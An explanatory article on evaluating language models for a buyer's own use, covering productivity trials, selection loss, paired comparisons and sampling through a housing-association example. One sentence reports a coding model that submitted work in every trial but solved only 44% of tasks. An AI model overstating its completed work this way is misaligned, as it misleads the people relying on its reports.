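Most trials with language models compare people who have a model with people who don't. The economist Ali Merali ran two experiments that also varied the model, with 13 models in each. Merali related people's results to the computing power used to train each model or to its release date, rather than to its benchmark average. Newer models and those trained with more computing power tend to score higher on benchmarks.

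In the first, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 short tasks, either with one of the models or without help. Three experienced translators graded the results. For every tenfold increase in a model's training compute, the translators took 12.3% less time and their grades rose by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. Earnings per minute, including bonuses for good work, rose by 16.1%. Slower translators benefited more, taking 21.1% less time for each tenfold increase, compared with 4.9% for faster ones.

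This is good evidence that stronger models can make people more productive. In the second, less encouraging experiment, Merali (2025, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*) gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers longer tasks, such as revising a report or analysing an experiment. They finished about 8% faster for each year of progress in the models. The estimated time saving from a tenfold increase in compute alone was about 6%, but this could easily have been chance (p ≈ 0.31).

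The quality of their work did not improve with better models. Merali also had experts grade the models' own answers to the analytical and writing tasks on the same scale.

| | Model's answer alone | Work by a person with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 3.3–3.7 | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models | about 5–6 | about 4.3 |

People without a model averaged 3.5. Participants improved the weaker models' answers but made the strongest models' answers worse. Submissions graded 5 or higher earned double pay, so many participants would have done better to submit the strongest models' answers unchanged.

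Professionals graded the models' own answers to the target tasks, so those grades are in effect a benchmark of the tasks. Even this benchmark didn't predict the quality of the assisted work, although newer models did save more time. Merali suggests that people can improve only on answers slightly better than their own, and that they edit much better ones down towards their own level. The result may not hold for current tools, because participants used a plain chat window and the models had little access to other software. A company that lets a model finish the work unaided would also avoid the problem, and could rely more on the model's own score.

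Models of similar age also differ little in how much time they save. At 8% a year, a model released three months after another would save about half a minute on a 25-minute task. A buyer choosing between two recent models might well care more about other differences.

### What a trial needs to test a ranking

A trial of one model can show that it helps users less than its score suggested, but it takes at least two models to show that benchmark averages put models in the wrong order. Here are two hypothetical cases with the same two invented models.

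| | Benchmark average | Users' correct decisions, world 1 | Users' correct decisions, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 45% | 45% |
| Model A | 90% | 44% | 44% |
| Model B | 80% | 38% | 52% |

If researchers test only model A, they get the same disappointing result in both worlds, even though the average ranks the models correctly in the first and wrongly in the second. The Oxford trial's 95% and 34% compare models alone with people using models, so they also show a difference in performance but not whether the ranking of models changes. METR's first trial compared work with and without AI, so it doesn't test the ranking either.

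To test whether benchmark averages rank models in the wrong order, a trial would randomly assign users to several models whose averages were recorded beforehand and give everyone the same interface and instructions. The researchers could then compare the models' ranking by average with their ranking by users' results, and calculate the selection loss in hours or correct decisions. A control group without a model would show whether even the best one was worth using. To be useful to buyers, the trial should include several models with similar averages.

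Trials with users are expensive when the models perform similarly, because detecting a small difference takes many users. If 40% of users succeed with one model and 60% with another, a trial needs about 95 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the success rates are 60% and 65%, it needs nearly 1,500 people per model.

Adding users also can't make up for having too few models. Merali's second experiment had more than 500 participants, but a comparison between the models' scores and their users' results would still have only 13 data points, one per model, so a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level.

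Each A/B test of a new version against an old one supplies a predicted difference and an observed one, so companies that run many tests can collect these pairs more quickly. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) compares the two across 39 live tests of a commercial recommender, which together involved a few hundred billion recommendations. Its predictions came from the service's own records instead of public benchmarks, but a company could make the same comparison for a benchmark average if it recorded each version's average before the live test.

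## How to test an average against one's own data

Few buyers can run dozens of live tests, but most can score their candidate models on a few hundred examples of their own work. Suppose a housing association wants a language model to sort tenants' messages into categories such as rent, repairs and emergencies. It has five candidates, A to E, and knows each one's average error over several public text-classification benchmarks.

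### Naming the decision

The association should decide how it will use the results before it sees them. It might want one model for every message, a different model for each kind of message, or no model at all, and a proxy can be good enough for one of these decisions but useless for another. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) shows that an evaluation can rank the models correctly on every task and still lead a buyer to the worst single model for all tasks together, because that choice also depends on how much the models differ on each task.

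Here the association wants to choose one model. Its staff misdirect 13% of messages, so a model must misdirect fewer, and the association will treat any difference of less than one point as a tie. *RehearsalBench* similarly fixed five criteria for agreement with real outcomes before making the comparison. German public institutions often choose a language model because of press coverage or its country of origin, according to *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for that sector.

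### Sampling the target data

The association draws 400 messages at random from the past year, and two employees agree on the right category for each. Random sampling did well in *AgentSSL* (2026), a study of AI agents that build models from mostly unlabelled data. The study compared ways of choosing which items to label before picking a model. With 25 labels or fewer, these methods did much better than methods that used no labels, and plain random sampling did best on average on one group of tasks. But a small sample can still lead to a poor choice. On one task, two of the more complex methods picked the best model with fewer than 25 labels, then switched to one with 30% worse accuracy after 40 labels.

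About 2% of the messages report emergencies such as gas leaks, so a random sample of 400 contains only about eight, and a single mistake changes the error rate on emergencies by about 12.5 percentage points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends sampling extra rare cases and then reweighting them. The association therefore adds 100 emergency messages from earlier years. It scores them separately, because adding them to the 400 would make emergencies about a fifth of the test.

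It also keeps all of these messages away from whoever writes the model's instructions. *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026), a study of small models trained to choose from fixed lists of options, found that its own development tests overestimated scores on private tests by 5.6 to 7.1 points and ranked two training methods in the wrong order.

### Scoring under the conditions of use

Every candidate should get the same messages, with the instructions, software and time limits it would have in actual use. Jarmak points out that people evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems, and many failures in those systems come from the software around the model. The scores should come from the employees' labels, not the model's own report. In one of Jarmak's examples, a model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them.

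Language models can also answer the same message differently each time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests running each item several times and averaging the results. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the items, two runs per item cut the variance of the average score by a third, four runs cut it by half, and further runs can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of items. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to get steadier scores, because this changes the model's behaviour.

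The association gets these results.

| Model | Public average error | Error on the 400 messages | Messages misdirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0% | 14.0% | 56 |
| B | 6.4% | 11.5% | 46 |
| C | 7.1% | 12.0% | 48 |
| D | 8.0% | 15.5% | 62 |
| E | 9.5% | 19.0% | 76 |

### Selection loss

Selection loss is a simple subtraction:

selection loss = target error of the chosen model − lowest target error among the candidates

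A has the lowest average error on the public benchmarks, but B has the lowest error on the tenants' messages, so the selection loss is 14.0 − 11.5, or 2.5 percentage points. If the association receives 10,000 messages a month, that is 250 more mistakes. A also makes more mistakes than the staff, so choosing it would have raised the error rate.

The rank correlation between the two columns of error rates is fairly high, at 0.7, but mainly because the public average puts D and E last, and the association would not have used those two anyway. Picking one of the five models at random would give an error rate 2.9 points above the best model's on average, so the public average was hardly better than chance at finding the best model.

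A buyer uses only the chosen model, so mistakes further down the ranking don't affect the buyer. The table compares the example with two other possible outcomes for five models.

| Outcome | Rank correlation | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|
| The tenants' messages | 0.7 | 2.5 points |
| Best model first, the other four in reverse order | 0 | 0 |
| Top two swapped, with target errors of 10% and 4% | 0.9 | 6 points |

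Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, found the same conflict in real data. They compared six methods of choosing among 43 image-recognition models for 22 tasks, and measured selection loss, which they call "simple regret". When they compared the methods two at a time, the method with the better rank correlation among the leading models picked the worse model in 43% of cases.

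Viola calculated the largest selection loss that a given correlation allows. With fifteen or more candidates and an ordinary correlation of 0.9, someone using the proxy could still pick a model that fails every item over one that makes no errors. In the example, the ordinary correlation is 0.86, and Viola's formula guarantees only that the loss is at most about 82 points. These are worst cases, and real proxies usually do far better.

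Selection loss is weak evidence on its own because it depends on a single choice. With five models, a useless proxy would select the best one time in five by chance and show no loss. The loss is therefore worth reporting together with the correlation and the expected loss from a random pick.

### Paired comparison

The 2.5-point gap might be due to chance in which messages the association drew. To find out, the association needs to know which messages each model got wrong.

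| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 324 | 20 |
| A wrong | 30 | 26 |

The gap comes entirely from the 50 messages that only one of the models got wrong. If b and c are the numbers that A alone and B alone got wrong, and n is the number of messages, the standard error of the gap is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives a standard error of √49.75/400, or about 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from −1.0 to 6.0 points, so A and B could be equally good. With 1,600 messages and the same proportions, the standard error is about 0.9 points and the interval runs from 0.8 to 4.2. That would be good evidence that B is better.

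| Messages | A alone wrong | B alone wrong | Standard error, same messages | Standard error, separate samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 30 | 20 | 1.8 points | 2.4 points |
| 1,600 | 120 | 80 | 0.9 points | 1.2 points |

The last column shows what would happen if each model got its own random sample of messages. One model might then get more of the rambling or ambiguous ones. When both models sort the same messages, a hard message tends to count against both, so its difficulty has little effect on the difference between them. The association would need about 715 separate messages per model to match the precision of 400 shared ones.

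*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates how large a difference between two models must be to be significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of the problems, the threshold is 11 points if the analyst compares only their overall scores, and 8 points if the analyst compares their results problem by problem. Averaging over repeated answers to each problem as well lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

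Pairing can also reduce the labelling needed. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) describes McNemar's test, a standard test for paired data, and notes that items on which both models are right or both are wrong give no information about the difference between them. If A and B put a message in the same category, they are either both right or both wrong, so the association doesn't need that message's label to compare them. It could have measured the gap by labelling only the messages on which A and B disagreed, between 50 and 76 of the 400. To learn either model's error rate, it would still need labels for a random sample.

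Miller recommends checking beforehand how many items a comparison needs. If two models disagree as often as A and B do, detecting a true gap of 2.5 points with 80% probability takes about 1,560 messages, and detecting a gap of one point takes nearly 10,000. These figures assume that the messages are independent. If tenants wrote several messages each, the uncertainty is larger. Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

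In a small sample, the measured selection loss also tends to be too high, because the winner is probably a little lucky, like the best of several variants on Chatbot Arena. If all five models were equally good and every pair disagreed as often as A and B, the model picked in advance would look about 1.5 points worse than the apparent winner on 400 messages. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) measured this luck on 14 benchmarks by choosing the top model on half of the tasks and scoring it again on the other half. The two scores differed by 2.4 points on average. The association should likewise estimate the winner's error rate on messages that weren't used to pick it.

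### Fixed items and the wider population

NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, which people often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the broader set of similar questions.

A made ten more mistakes than B on the 400 messages. If each model always gives the same answer to the same message, the difference on these messages is certain. The standard error of 1.8 points describes how much the gap would vary across other samples of 400 from the same stream. That variation matters because the association wants to sort next year's messages.

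NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If a model's answers vary, repeated runs reduce the uncertainty about both accuracies, but only more questions can reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. NIST also describes a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty along with each language model's ability. Using results from 22 language models, NIST shows that this method can give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, though it requires more assumptions.

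Neither quantity applies to questions of a different kind from those tested. Generalized accuracy on public news articles is weak evidence of accuracy on tenants' messages, however many articles there are. Similarly, 400 summer messages wouldn't represent a winter in which half the complaints are about boilers.

### Further checks on the average

**Does the average beat the best single benchmark?** Suppose the association finds that B came first on one of ten public benchmarks. If the winner of each benchmark were random, B would come first on at least one of the ten 89% of the time. In Facebook's speech experiment, one test set predicted better than the average did, but a buyer should choose such a benchmark using some models and then test it on others. Kwon and colleagues found that earlier studies of model selection had let results on the target influence the choice of predictors. Correcting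 this and a similar problem lowered the reported ranking scores by 14% on average. They then compared several ways of choosing predictors without target results.

| How to choose the model | Average selection loss over 22 tasks |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet alone | 7.2 points |
| Average accuracy on the other datasets | 5.8 points |
| The same, with more weight on similar datasets | 4.7 points |
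| The same weights, assigned to datasets at random | 9.1 points |

The plain average beat ImageNet but still lost nearly six points. Weighting helped only when the weights reflected real similarity, and using the single most similar dataset was worse than the plain average. Comparing an average with simpler predictors is also useful. For predicting the effects of changes in companies, *RehearsalBench* found that a model's price alone put 67% of pairs in the right order, compared with 60% for the LMArena leaderboard.

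**Does it hold within groups of users?** Suppose 100 of the 400 messages are transcribed voicemails, and B misdirects 22 of them while C misdirects 15. That seven-point gap could matter a great deal to tenants who can't easily write, but its standard error is probably four or five points, so the association should collect more voicemails before acting on it. A few unusual cases can also strongly affect a result. Excluding two changes at US banks lowers the rank correlation in *RehearsalBench* from 0.92 to 0.73.

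**Does the correlation hold among the leading models?** It is usually weaker there because their scores span a narrower range. Among A, B and C the rank correlation is −0.5, compared with 0.7 for all five models. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, using eight benchmarks instead of four raised the share of correctly ordered pairs among closely ranked recent models only from 69% to 71%. Those pairs were checked against another benchmark, so agreement with a buyer's own data may well be lower.

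**Does the relation hold for new model families?** A developer may train its next models differently, and the relation between the average and the target may then no longer apply. Viola shows that results from five models guarantee little about a sixth, even if it is drawn from the same population. With five models, any limit on the selection loss that is valid at the 95% level will be too loose to rule anything out at least 70% of the time. The association should keep its test messages private and run each serious new candidate on them.

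**Are the models independent?** Versions of one model tend to succeed and fail together. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) represents this as a component that all models in a family share. Suppose a buyer tests three versions from each of two developers, and the average ranks the better family above the other but reverses the order within each. The rank correlation over the six models is still 0.54, although the average has only identified the better family. To avoid some of this double counting, *Balance of Benchmarks* reduced 57 listed configurations to 30 by keeping one reasoning setting for each model version.

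### How far to rely on the average

A public average is often good enough to make a shortlist when models differ widely in quality. If the association had tested only the two models with the best averages, it would have found B and lost nothing. If it had picked two models at random, it would have lost about one point on average. Researchers call the loss from testing only the top few candidates "shortlist regret". Viola estimates that, if the published success rates were exact, using a simulator to choose which robot controllers to test would have saved between 21% and 100% of the physical trials in seven of eight published studies, and none in the eighth.

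The average is a poor basis for the final choice when the leaders are close. In a different *Position* paper, on state-of-the-art claims, Oh (2026) examined comparisons between top models on ten leaderboards. In more than half of them, the model with the better average failed at least one simple check, such as winning on more than 60% of the tasks or staying ahead when a fifth of the datasets were removed. For example, if A's 0.4-point lead over B on the public average covers eight benchmarks, and A beats B by five points on one of them, removing that benchmark puts B ahead.

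A benchmark average is also not enough when the work differs from the benchmarks. *Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks* (2026) found that rankings on public tables didn't carry over to company data, where a model built to handle text entries did particularly well. Buyers can check for obvious gaps in the benchmarks before collecting their own data. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches more than 20 collections of benchmarks for items resembling a given use. A search for programming in Go found far fewer matches than one for programming in Python, so a high "programming" score may mostly reflect performance in Python.

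Finally, an average can't reflect how serious each mistake is for a particular buyer. B and C are within one point of each other, so the association treats them as tied under its own rule and turns to the 100 extra emergencies. It decides that misdirecting an emergency is as bad as 20 ordinary mistakes.

| Model | Emergencies misdirected, out of 100 | Cost per 1,000 messages, in ordinary mistakes |
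|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 174 |
| B | 12 | 161 |
| C | 3 | 131 |

C is now clearly the best choice, and it would still beat B if a mistake on an emergency counted as only four ordinary mistakes. But its overall error rate of 12.0% has a confidence interval from about 9% to 15%, so the association doesn't yet know whether C makes fewer mistakes than its staff. It can find out with another paired comparison, in which C and the staff sort the same new messages for a few weeks while the staff's decisions still determine where each message goes.
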